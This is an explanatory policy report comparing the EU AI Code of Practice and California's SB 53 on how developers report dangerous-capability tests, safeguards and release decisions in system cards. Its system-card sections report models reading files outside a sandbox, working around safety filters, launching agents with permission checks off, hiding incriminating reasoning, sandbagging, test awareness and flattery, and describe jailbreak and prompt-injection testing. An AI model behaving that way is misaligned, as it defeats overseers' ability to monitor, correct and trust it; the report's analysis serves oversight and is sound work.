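> As our framework requires, we assessed whether the model could carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. It did not reach our threshold for this risk. We have added safeguards against misuse. No third-party evaluators took part.

A reader cannot detect the problem, or even tell that the result was close, because the summary contains no score. The summary probably would not breach the act's ban on misleading statements, as long as the mistake was honest and reasonable. The company would be in a weaker position if its own statisticians had warned that the data did not exclude the threshold.

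A typical system card entry might be more specific:

> We gave the model standard security tools and tested it on an internal set of network attack challenges. Without safeguards, it succeeded in 62% of attempts (95% confidence interval 55–69%), which is below our threshold of 70%. Human experts succeeded in 45%. With safeguards, the model's success rate fell to 8%.

Most readers would find this entry reassuring, and the confidence interval would make it look careful. A statistician could infer from the 7-point margin that there were about 200 attempts, but not how many different tasks they covered. If the company had added "40 tasks, five attempts each", any reader who knew some statistics could have calculated the wider range.

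A Model Report entry would give the AI Office more to work with:

> The evaluation has 40 practice networks, which our security team built and kept out of the training data. A script checks whether the model has retrieved a hidden file. We made five attempts per network, with a limit of eight hours each, and spent three weeks improving the prompts and tools. Without safeguards, the model succeeded in 124 of 200 attempts (62%). If we treat attempts as independent, the 95% interval is 55–69%, below our threshold of 70%. The model solved 20 networks on all five attempts, four on three attempts, six on two and 10 on none. Our previous model succeeded in 78 attempts. With safeguards, the new model succeeded in 16 attempts when we used prompts designed to get around refusals. Twelve security professionals with the same tools and time limit succeeded in 45% of their attempts. Our four testers had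 full access to the model with and without safeguards for 25 business days. We attach five randomly chosen transcripts from each version.

The company has made the same mistake here, but the AI Office could find it. The results for each network show that repeated attempts at the same task mostly had the same outcome. A calculation based on the 40 networks gives a margin of about 13 points and a range of 49% to 75%, so the test does not show whether the model has crossed the danger threshold. With the same pattern of results, the company would need about 110 networks to bring the top of the range down to 70%.

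An official might also notice that the model solved 30 of the 40 networks (75%) at least once. If the threshold is meant to cover an attacker who can keep trying, the average success rate is the wrong number to compare with it.

The 8% figure is ambiguous in the same way. The 16 successes could come from as few as four networks or as many as 16, so an attacker with five tries at each network could get into anywhere from 10% to 40% of them despite the safeguards. The random transcripts would be little help, because five drawn from the run with safeguards would have only about a one in three chance of including a success.

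The Code does not explicitly require results for each task. "All results" can reasonably be read to include them, but a company might report only the total of 124. If it also stated the numbers of tasks and attempts, the AI Office would know that the true margin could be much wider than 7 points, and could ask for the results for each task.

### Proposals from researchers

STREAM is the most detailed proposal for reporting tests of dangerous abilities. McCaslin and colleagues published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups, some of which are alternatives to each other, such as those for human and automated grading. A report gets half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting it completely. Developers can leave out dangerous details without losing points if they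 show those details to an independent body and include its statement in the report.

A card that followed STREAM would have exposed the invented company's mistake by stating the number of tasks as well as the number of runs. Under STREAM, a card should also state whether the developer chose its danger threshold before or after seeing the results. A company that picked 70% after scoring 62% would have given readers much weaker evidence than one that chose it beforehand.

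Version 1 of STREAM covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, although its designers expect that others could easily extend it to areas such as cybersecurity. It also judges only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for describing a badly designed test perfectly. A high score therefore does not indicate whether a model is safe. Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three of the more detailed reports from spring 2025 and found seven criteria that none of the reports met.

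The Code covers much of STREAM, and SB 53 very little.

| STREAM group | Main contents | The Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Threat tested, decisive scores, sample question | Covers threats and samples; does not require a decisive score for each test | At most, the risk assessed |
| Test construction and scoring | Number and format of questions, scoring, checks on graders | Covers tasks and scoring; suggests checks on graders | Not required |
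| Elicitation | Model version, active safeguards, prompts and tools | Covered | Not required |
| Performance | Scores, margins of error, number of runs, other test conditions | Covers all relevant results and settings; suggests statistical checks | Summary of results |
| Baselines | Who took the test and how well they did | Requires a comparison where applicable; does not ask who took part | Not required |
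| Interpretation | Conclusions, what would overturn them, forecasts, disagreements | Covers most of this, but not disagreements among testers | Conclusions only |

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) is a broader project meant to make existing results easier to interpret. It avoids giving developers another form to fill in, because they had rarely taken up earlier forms and checklists. Its software gathers published results from many sources and links each score to a particular part of a benchmark and scoring rule. Without those links, a claim such as "99% on MATH", a mathematics benchmark, might refer to any of several sets of problems.

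The underlying framework has five parts: evaluation design, preparation, the run itself, later access and maintenance, and publication. For each result, the software flags problems with reproducibility, completeness, provenance (who reported the score) and comparability with other scores, but it does not give a grade. Specialists see a list of missing settings, while officials and other readers get a plain sentence, for example that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model.

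Reuel and colleagues used the software on more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of distinct combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For ordinary tests, the software checks for only two settings: the limit on answer length and the "temperature", which controls how random the model's answers are. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outsider, the developers' entries contained none of these settings, compared with 17% for the outsiders' entries. Some developers may have published the settings in documents that the software did not capture, but readers would still have to find them.

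They also found that organisations often report different scores for the same model. In 52% of the 181 cases where more than one organisation had reported a result on the same measure, the results differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't account for chance variation, so some of these differences may be due to chance. But 98% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a result from only one party, so readers can rarely make such a comparison.

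The Code covers much of what Evaluation Cards includes on the design, preparation and running of an evaluation. Evaluation Cards also includes publishing test plans in advance, which the Code does not require. The Code's comparisons are between versions of one developer's model, so they would not show that a rival had tested the same ability in an easier way. SB 53 overlaps with Evaluation Cards mainly on provenance, through its summary of third-party involvement.

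Governments have started to write their own guidance. NAAIMES, a network whose members include the EU, the UK and the US, completed its first best practice document in July 2026. The document cites Appendix 3 of the Code and advises evaluators to record every change they make while eliciting a model's abilities, along with the reason and the effect on results. It is meant for outside testers and does not cover human uplift studies, tests of safeguards or tests of models that act over many steps. Frontier developers rely heavily on all three, and the invented cyber evaluation is an example of the last. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the network will next give particular attention to agents.

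The Code requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations, but the field has few agreed methods. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A fixed template would make reports easier to compare, but ISED warns that an overly rigid one could encourage developers to game it or discourage better methods. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit gaming by asking for specific facts, such as the experience of the people who wrote the questions, because a developer can answer a vague prompt without revealing much. They also found that many of their criteria need only a few sentences, which weakens the objection that good reporting takes too much work.

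### Twelve questions for judging a report

These questions combine the Code's requirements with the parts of STREAM that go further. They apply to any of the three kinds of report, though a minimal SB 53 summary would leave most unanswered.

1. Which danger does the test concern, and which parts of it does the test leave out?
2. What score would have changed the developer's conclusion, and did the developer choose it before seeing the results?
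3. How many separate tasks did the model face, and how did the developer choose them?
4. Can the reader see some examples, preferably random ones?
5. Who or what scored the answers, and did anyone check the scoring?
6. Which version of the model did the developer test, with which safeguards, and how does it differ from the one on sale?
7. What prompts, tools, time and number of attempts did the model get, and could a determined attacker do better?
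8. Is there a margin of error, and does it allow for repeated attempts at the same task?
9. Does the report include every relevant test, as well as results for earlier models and under other conditions?
10. Who provided the human baseline, and did they take the same test with the same tools and time?
11. Did anyone seriously try to get around the safeguards, and how often did they succeed?
12. Did the testers have enough expertise, access and time to find a dangerous ability if the model had one?

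## What published system cards contain

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, and its contents list shows that fewer than a quarter of them cover weapons, cyberattacks and the risk of the model acting on its own. Fable and Mythos are one model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos answers more questions on biology and cybersecurity and is open only to vetted customers.

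| Chapter | Pages | Closest legal requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risks under Anthropic's own framework | 31 | Both laws |
| Cyber | 14 | Both laws, though SB 53 counts only attacks without meaningful human oversight |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Partly the Code's wider search for risks |
| Safety of agents | 13 | Partly the Code, which covers manipulation |
| Alignment | 49 | Both laws, as evidence on loss of control |
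| Model welfare | 27 | None |
| General capabilities | 40 | The Code asks only for a high-level description |

Alignment here means whether the model behaves as its developer and users intend. It gets more pages than the severe-risk and cyber chapters together.

OpenAI arranges its cards differently, and it changed the order during 2026. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, the chapter on severe risks starts on page 71. The earlier pages cover health advice, factual errors, alignment and, for nearly 30 pages, whether people can still monitor the model's reasoning. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November, with the severe-risk material near the front. The biology tests are on pages 7 to 22, according to Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Neither law prescribes an order, but a reader who wants to know about weapons will find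 the second card much easier to use.

A company with a short model card may publish more detail elsewhere. Google DeepMind summarises its evaluation results in its model cards and publishes the full results in separate safety reports. A comparison of Google's card with Anthropic's is therefore incomplete without Google's safety report.

### Ratings for severe risks

Each developer rates its models on its own scale. A model crosses Anthropic's first threshold for chemical and biological risk, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 above the first threshold and below the second, "with some uncertainty". It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misaligned behaviour from very low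 to low, because models had behaved badly in some recent cybersecurity evaluations.

Anthropic released the next version on 9 November (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026) and again decided that the model fell short of CB-2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews most of these cards at length, agreed with that decision but disputed Anthropic's autonomy rating (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

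OpenAI's levels are High and Critical. GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI says this means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That is close to SB 53's cyber category. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the two GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, are also Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. Of the two, only Astra is High for AI self-improvement.

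xAI used a simpler scheme in 2025. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) sorts severe risks into two main categories, malicious use and loss of control.

These ratings are useful for comparing models from the same company but poor for comparing models across companies. For example, a reader cannot tell whether a model that OpenAI rates High for biology would pass or fail Anthropic's CB-2 test without looking at the evaluations behind the rating.

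### Two sets of biology tests

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave teams of people a research problem and let them use the model. There were two scenarios, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. Graders then scored the teams' reports. Mowshowitz quotes the main results from the card:

- No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, against 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.
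- Of 16 participants in each scenario, 13 on bacteriophages and 14 on rare earths said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

The first result is reassuring, and the other two are much less so. At eight hours per working day, 15 days is 120 hours, or seven and a half times the 16 hours in the participants' question, and the estimate for the older model is a little over four times those 16 hours. Readers need to know which of these measures decides the rating, and Mowshowitz complains that it is unclear how high a number would have put the model over the threshold.

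The comparison with people working alone is also weak, because graders guessed how long the work would have taken and participants guessed what they could have done. Giving another group the same task without the model would have provided a measurement. The figure of 13 out of 16 is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 93% even if all 16 answers were independent. Answers from people who worked in the same team probably were not.

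Anthropic reports that the teams had significant trouble with the product and its tools, which was not necessarily the model's fault. A well-organised attacker might fix such problems, so the feasibility scores may understate what the model can contribute. But Anthropic also found frequent errors of judgement, such as treating small variations on existing work as new.

OpenAI's November card has several biology tests that Turner had not seen before. In one, Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that it will support a given hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly, so the answers could not have leaked into the training data from a published paper. This is a strength, but the sample is small. If each experiment gave one right or wrong answer and the model got half of them right, the margin of error would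 be about 21 percentage points.

EUREKA-Bench tests whether the model can invent new methods for computational biology. Graders score novelty separately from accuracy, because a model could score well on accuracy by copying a known method. OpenAI reasons that scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that nobody has anticipated.

An outside company, Sequitur Research, ran a third test in a simulated laboratory. GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, without human guidance once a run began. The simulated work would have taken several weeks. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for a concerning result, so no score on this test could have changed the rating by itself, but the test can still show whether the next model is better.

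All three tests are closer to what a weapons programme would need than the multiple-choice quizzes that developers relied on in 2025, but they are harder to score and to compare with human performance. In the contents list of its November card, OpenAI separates the evaluations used to assess each level from "additional informational assessments", so readers can at least tell which tests counted.

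OpenAI also asked two experts in pandemic science to try to get dangerous ideas out of a version of the model without its usual safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. OpenAI published their overall verdict, that the model struggled to combine known concepts into new threats, but withheld the details as too hazardous. The verdict applies to the kind of attacker they imitated, and the two experts might have got further if they had done their best to design a threat with the model.

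### Tests of safeguards

The reporting on safeguards is more exact. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give help it was trained to refuse. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks on biology, violence and cybersecurity that other AI models had generated. It ran the tests without the filters that protect the public product, and reports the refusal rates with 95% confidence intervals. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that was not used in training, so the results show whether Astra had learned to resist jailbreaks in general or only familiar ones.

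Earlier OpenAI models did worse on these prompts, but the comparison is biased in Astra's favor because, as OpenAI points out, the attackers had instructions to beat the earlier models.

A second test lets the attacker continue the conversation and change tactics. OpenAI reports results for different numbers of attempts, and Astra passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. This is the right way to measure resistance to a determined attacker.

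In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. OpenAI reports that resistance to these attacks rose from 96.23% for the previous model to 99.79% for Astra, which means failures fell from about one in 27 to one in 476. If each attack succeeded independently at that rate, someone who tried 500 times would still have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

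An external evaluator can find out whether the tested version of a model matches the released one. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions with different safeguards. With the external filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused all such requests. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused them throughout. Testing only those versions would not have shown how much the early version depended on its filters.

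SecureBio had less time than the Code's guideline of at least 20 business days. It got access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, which gave it 15 weekdays, and it had the updated launch candidates for only the last six.

The table below applies each of the twelve questions for judging a report to a suitable evaluation, so each verdict covers only that evaluation, not the whole card.

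| Question | Example from a 2026 card | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Danger tested | Mythos 5.1: separate groups of automated biology tests for known and new weapons | Met |
| 2. Decisive score | GPT-6.2 laboratory simulation: no threshold yet | Not met, as OpenAI acknowledges |
| 3. Number and choice of tasks | GPT-6.2 Bio-Probe: 21 unpublished results from seven academics | Met |
| 4. Examples | GPT-6 Astra: extracts of reasoning that illustrate flagged cases | Partly met, since OpenAI chose them |
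| 5. Scoring | Mythos 5.2 team exercise: graders' scores, including feasibility out of 10 | Partly met |
| 6. Version tested | GPT-6 Astra jailbreak tests: the model without production filters | Met |
| 7. Effort and attempts | GPT-6 Astra: attackers that adapt, with results by number of attempts | Met |
| 8. Margin of error | GPT-6 Astra: 95% intervals on fixed jailbreak prompts | Met for the margin |
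| 9. All tests and earlier models | Mythos 5.2 team exercise: comparison with Opus 5.5 | Partly met; a reader cannot check that nothing is left out |
| 10. Human baseline | Mythos 5.2 team exercise: estimated time without the model | Partly met |
| 11. Attacks on safeguards | GPT-6 Astra: automated jailbreaks with refusal rates | Met |
| 12. Expertise, access and time | GPT-6.2: two pandemic experts with an unrestricted model | Met for expertise and access |

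Developers describe the model version and the attacks quite well. They are least clear about how to interpret the results, including what result would have worried them and how well people would have done without the model.

### Material that neither law requires

Some chapters have no counterpart in either law. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 includes 27 pages on model welfare, covering whether the model might have interests of its own and how it responds to its circumstances. The company interviewed the model repeatedly and looked for signs of distress during training. The model described its situation in mildly positive terms, but often added that it might do so only because of its training.

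Another 40 pages cover capability benchmarks in subjects such as programming, office work and chemistry. Customers probably read these more closely than anything else in the card. Some also matter for safety, since a model that is very good at designing proteins may be useful to people who want to cause harm.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card covers health advice, factual errors, and behaviour with users under 18. It reports tests of whether the model helps teenagers engage in disordered eating or dangerous challenges, and whether it encourages them to depend on it emotionally. The Code's wider search for risks could lead a developer to examine some of these subjects, but nearly all of them fall outside SB 53.

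Both companies also publish unfavorable findings about their models. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent models and gave undesirable answers to harmful one-off requests somewhat more often. An outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in a sandbox, a closed test environment, to read files outside it. In Anthropic's own use, the model occasionally worked around safety filters or started helper agents with permission checks switched off. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, or fewer than 100 per million.

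OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. The model has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. It was able to do badly on an evaluation without getting caught when testers told it to.

Developers sometimes correct a card after publication. OpenAI's change log for GPT-6 Astra records new figures for a health benchmark, after a configuration error in the first run, and a longer explanation of the limits of its alignment tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has a similar log, which begins two days after publication and includes corrections to figures labelled with the wrong model's name. It helps to cite the version of a card, since a number copied on launch day may no longer appear in it.

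### Models that suspect a test

Another voluntary disclosure covers evaluation awareness, the term researchers use for a model recognising that it is being tested. Models increasingly do this. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently with a real customer, so this disclosure affects how far readers can rely on the rest of the system card.

In its card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic measured this with an automated audit, in which one AI system puts the model through many invented situations. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity then examined each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model's awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure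 the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes these figures.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports a much higher figure for a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Both figures can be right, because a model may consider the possibility almost every time even if this affects its choices less than half the time.

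The 96% figure makes a clean test result much less informative. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent alignment tests and sees no serious misbehaviour. As a rule of thumb, the true rate is then below 3/1,000, or 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But if the model suspects a test in 960 of them, only 40 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and those rule out only a rate above about 3/40, or 7.5%. Even that bound assumes the 40 tests resemble ordinary use, which they may not, since something about them kept the model from suspecting a test.

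This is the worst case, in which the 960 other tests provide no information about ordinary behaviour. A model that suspects a test could still behave exactly as it would otherwise, as Anthropic asks Claude to do in its published constitution. Suspicion could also make behaviour worse, if the model concludes that nothing it does will have real consequences. Readers therefore need to know the size and direction of the effect of suspicion, and cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of either.

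Developers can estimate how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. They can identify the internal activity that goes with that suspicion, suppress it and run the same test again. Anthropic tried this for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and in some cases saw more misaligned behaviour. The method is imperfect because suppressing one kind of activity may disturb others, but readers can use the estimate to adjust the headline result.

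OpenAI looks at a related behaviour it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, the company revised the section to stress that it counts only metagaming in the model's written reasoning. This limit is important because the model has become better at controlling what it writes there, so a lower count could mean that it thinks less about its graders or that it writes less of this thinking down.

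This problem affects tests of dangerous abilities less. A model cannot solve a hard biology problem just because it suspects it is being tested, though it can fail deliberately, which is known as sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. The 96% figure is therefore a stronger reason to doubt a card's alignment results than its capability scores.

### What changed after the laws

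In *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues compared the third draft of the Code with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For each measure in the draft, they collected passages from frameworks and model cards in which a company described or promised something similar, but they did not score the companies. They found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. The drafters of the Code had therefore largely built on what leading companies already said they did, though a promise in a framework does not prove that the company kept it.

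For its *AI Safety Index* of summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, gathered evidence on 33 indicators and asked a panel of experts to grade seven developers. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. The other four developers were xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

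The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, covers much more than safety. It gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies, on subjects such as training data, computing power and the model's effects after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. New indicators and newly added companies may explain part of the fall. A company with a high score is open about its models in general but could still say little about weapons tests.

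Anthropic was already publishing detailed cards before either law applied. Its 120-page card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, had chapters on safeguards, agents, alignment, welfare and severe risks. The September 2026 card covers the same subjects and is about 90 pages longer. A chapter on general capabilities, which the 2025 card did not have and no law requires, accounts for 40 of those pages. The June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had 319 pages. The September card is about a third shorter, although Anthropic's legal duties did not change between the two.

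The laws' influence is clearest in the introduction to the September card. Anthropic names both the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), and refers readers to a Frontier Compliance Framework that explains how the company meets them. It also identifies its Irish subsidiary as the provider of its models in the European Economic Area.

The same few pages contain most of the product information on SB 53's list. They include how to contact the company, the fact that the model is multilingual and produces only text, and where to find the rules on prohibited uses. Anthropic also states there that it ran most evaluations itself and used external evaluators for some, which is relevant to the SB 53 summary of third-party involvement. These items take up little space, which suggests that a company with a long card can meet much of SB 53 by adding a page or two.

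Anthropic now tests whether its model could run an online influence campaign, and compares the result with a "Tier 2 harmful manipulation threshold". The 2025 card set no threshold for manipulation. A version of Mythos 5.1 trained without refusals scored within the Tier 2 range, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy for the model and used simulated people. The Code, unlike SB 53, requires tiers for this risk, so it is probably part of the reason the card includes this test, though Anthropic might have added it anyway as its models became more persuasive.

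Google started with a much sparser card, the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which came out weeks after the model. It left the results on dangerous abilities to later reports, "including one coming soon". Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments, and quoted a governance expert who called the card meagre. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short and drew similar criticism. Anyone can download Llama 4 and run it without Meta's filters, so tests without safeguards matter most for such a model.

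By November 2025 Google was publishing more. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind promises more essential information than in earlier cards, and mentions training data, distribution and intended uses. A separate safety report explains how Google DeepMind chose its scenarios for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Its staff used published research, case studies, expert surveys and their own judgement, and describe the resulting estimates of harm as highly uncertain.

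The timing and the new subjects are both consistent with an effect of regulation. The EU duties had applied for three months, and SB 53 would take effect within weeks. The Code's transparency chapter covers training data, and SB 53 requires intended uses. But Google says the information will help developers who build on its models, and months of bad publicity may also have influenced it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published in the first weeks after SB 53 took effect, opens with the same description of a model card's purpose as the previous card, so Google seems to have made the larger change before California could require it.

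xAI's Grok 4 card is dated 20 August 2025, six weeks after the company released the model. For a covered model released today, SB 53 would make that too late. A deadline is easier to enforce than a standard of detail, so this may be where the law does most for readers of the sparser developers' cards.

Several other things changed at the same time as the law. The models became more dangerous, and a company has more to explain when its model can break into well-protected systems. There were also serious incidents, such as in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Part of the GPT-6 Astra card covers the controls OpenAI introduced afterwards. Competition probably matters too, because business customers compare these documents and a rival's omission is easy to point out. These pressures could explain most of the growth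 in Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards. They explain less well why Anthropic adopted the Code's manipulation category and tier system, or why a company would name its Irish subsidiary in a safety document.

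## Explaining the decision to release a model

A developer may release a model even if it scores high on tests of dangerous abilities. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale. Later that month it shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations of its behaviour. To judge either decision, readers need to know how OpenAI reasoned from the results to the decision. The EU Model Report must include that reasoning for a released model, but California's transparency report can omit most of it.

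### From test results to acceptable risk

Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory may release a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The Code does not define "acceptable". Each signatory sets its own criteria in its framework and must explain why those criteria keep the risk acceptable. At least one of the framework's capability tiers must be above the model's current level, so a developer whose model has passed every tier has to define a higher one.

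Measure 7.2 requires the developer to give a detailed justification for going ahead, including its safety margin, and to describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer must also explain how it made the decision and whether outsiders, such as governments or external evaluators, influenced it.

The safety margin is the allowance a developer makes for being wrong. Samwald and colleagues want it to account for the chance that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed something, or that attackers get past the safeguards. They say the margin should be "appropriate" for the risk but don't prescribe a number.

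In the invented cyber evaluation from earlier, the company has no margin at all, because the properly calculated range of 49% to 75% includes its danger threshold of 70%. Even if the measured score of 62% were exactly right, better hacking tools might add eight points within months of release. The company would do better to treat the 70% tier as reached and base its case on safeguards. After further work and new tests, its justification might read:

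> Our test cannot rule out that the model has reached the 70% tier, so we assume it has. At this tier, our framework requires us to restrict network tools to vetted security firms and to filter everyone else's requests. With these safeguards on, attackers who had 50 attempts at each of our 40 practice networks broke into two. The upper end of the 95% interval for that result is 17%, which is below our limit of 20%. Our case for release no longer holds if someone publishes a reliable way around the filters, if an unvetted customer gets the network tools, or if the model's score without safeguards rises above 85%, the threshold for our next tier. An external evaluator asked for a second week of attacks on the filters, and our safety committee approved the release after we ran them.

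An official could still object that three percentage points is a small allowance for attackers more skilled than the testers, or ask why 20% is tolerable. Both points concern the company's judgement, and the AI Office can raise them only if the company has written that judgement down.

The conditions of failure also matter after release, because the Code lists one of them coming true as an example of grounds for updating the Model Report. The AI Office could check a specific condition, such as a published way around the filters, by reading the news, but a vague one, such as "significant new evidence of risk", would leave the developer to decide whether it had been met.

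On the decision to release, California's SB 53 requires a large developer only to summarise the "other steps taken" to fulfil its framework. The invented company might only need to add that it had applied the safeguards its framework requires and that its safety committee had approved the release. SB 53 does not require the report to give a safety margin, conditions of failure or an account of disagreements. The public framework must describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, but it does not have to describe how that review went for a particular release.

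SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks and forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. A company that released a model in breach of its framework could therefore face a penalty. But the law does not require the framework to keep risk acceptable. A company with a lax framework could release a dangerous model and accurately report that it had taken every step the framework required. A signatory of the Code also writes its own framework, but has to defend it to the AI Office.

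### Intended behaviour and system prompts

Many arguments for release assume that the model will do what its developer intends, such as refusing to help with weapons or staying within its assigned task. Measure 7.1 therefore requires the developer to specify the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, and the topics on which it should refuse. A document that describes intended behaviour in this way is called a model specification. The developer must also provide the system prompt, which is the set of instructions the model receives before a conversation begins.

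The Code does not state how detailed a specification must be. In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, Chan (2026) derives four criteria from the purpose of the rule, which Chan takes to be helping the AI Office judge whether a developer's safeguards suit the risks.

First, the specification should include every intended behaviour that could significantly affect a systemic risk. An earlier version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude had no principles on autonomy, although autonomy is directly relevant to loss of control. The AI Office could look for such gaps by comparing the specification with the company's other material. For example, a developer that advertises a model's ability to work alone presumably has intentions about how the model should behave when unsupervised.

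Second, each principle needs enough detail to settle the questions that matter for risk. An instruction to refuse requests for help obtaining chemical or biological weapons leaves open whether the model may explain in general terms how such weapons work. Those facts could help an attacker, but students and defenders also need them. A principle can settle this question and still be short, such as a ban on all information about building such weapons, "even general factual information".

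Third, the developer should explain how the model ought to handle significant conflicts. OpenAI's Model Spec has more than 800 possible conflicts between pairs of principles, and Chan does not expect a developer to work through them all. The important ones include conflicts between honesty and withholding dangerous information, and between a user's instructions and instructions hidden in a web page. OpenAI handles many conflicts at once with a "chain of command" that ranks principles and instructions.

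The last criterion is the most open to dispute. The Code refers to "the system prompt" in the singular, but Chan argues that a developer should provide the prompts for all of its own products that use the model. xAI's chat prompt for Grok 4 included an instruction to take a non-partisan view on certain political questions, but the prompt for its programming interface did not. An official who saw only the chat prompt could overestimate the programming interface's protection against manipulation. If the AI Office rejected Chan's reading, it could probably still request the prompts as part of the documentation that signatories must keep on how a model fits into their products. Chan does not think the rule generally covers prompts written by customers.

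This part of the Model Report adds the least to what the leading developers already publish. OpenAI's Model Spec gives detailed descriptions, examples and exceptions, and Anthropic's current constitution explains its principles at much greater length than the old one. xAI has published Grok 4's system prompts, though some other developers keep theirs private. SB 53's items on intended uses and restrictions concern what customers may do with a model, not how the model should respond.

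A specification describes how the developer wants a model to behave, but the model may behave differently. The specification is useful because it gives everyone a standard to measure the model against. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model began to flatter users, contrary to its intended behaviour. Without a written specification, the company could more easily have called the flattery a matter of taste.

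### Safeguards, security and future plans

Four other parts of the Model Report have no express counterpart in SB 53's transparency report.

| Subject | What the Code requires | Closest material already public |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards (Measure 7.3) | Each safeguard, why it is robust enough, and its limits | System cards and Anthropic's risk reports |
| Security (Measure 7.3) | Which attackers the developer aims to keep out, and how | An appendix to Anthropic's risk reports; a list of protections from OpenAI |
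| Plans (Measure 7.3) | How the developer intends to improve the model over the next six months, how future models may differ, and new safeguards | Anthropic's safety roadmap, mainly for safeguards and security |
| Wider risk (Measure 7.5) | Anything about the model that materially changes the risks from AI or the ways of controlling them | Individual findings, such as OpenAI's on monitoring GPT-6 Astra |

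A description of how a safeguard works can be accurate and still give a false idea of the protection in place if it omits the safeguard's limits. Anthropic, for example, uses classifiers, separate programs that check conversations, to block help with biological weapons. They were meant to cover its models from May 2025, but The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that they did not run on conversations with contractors until April 2026, eleven months later.

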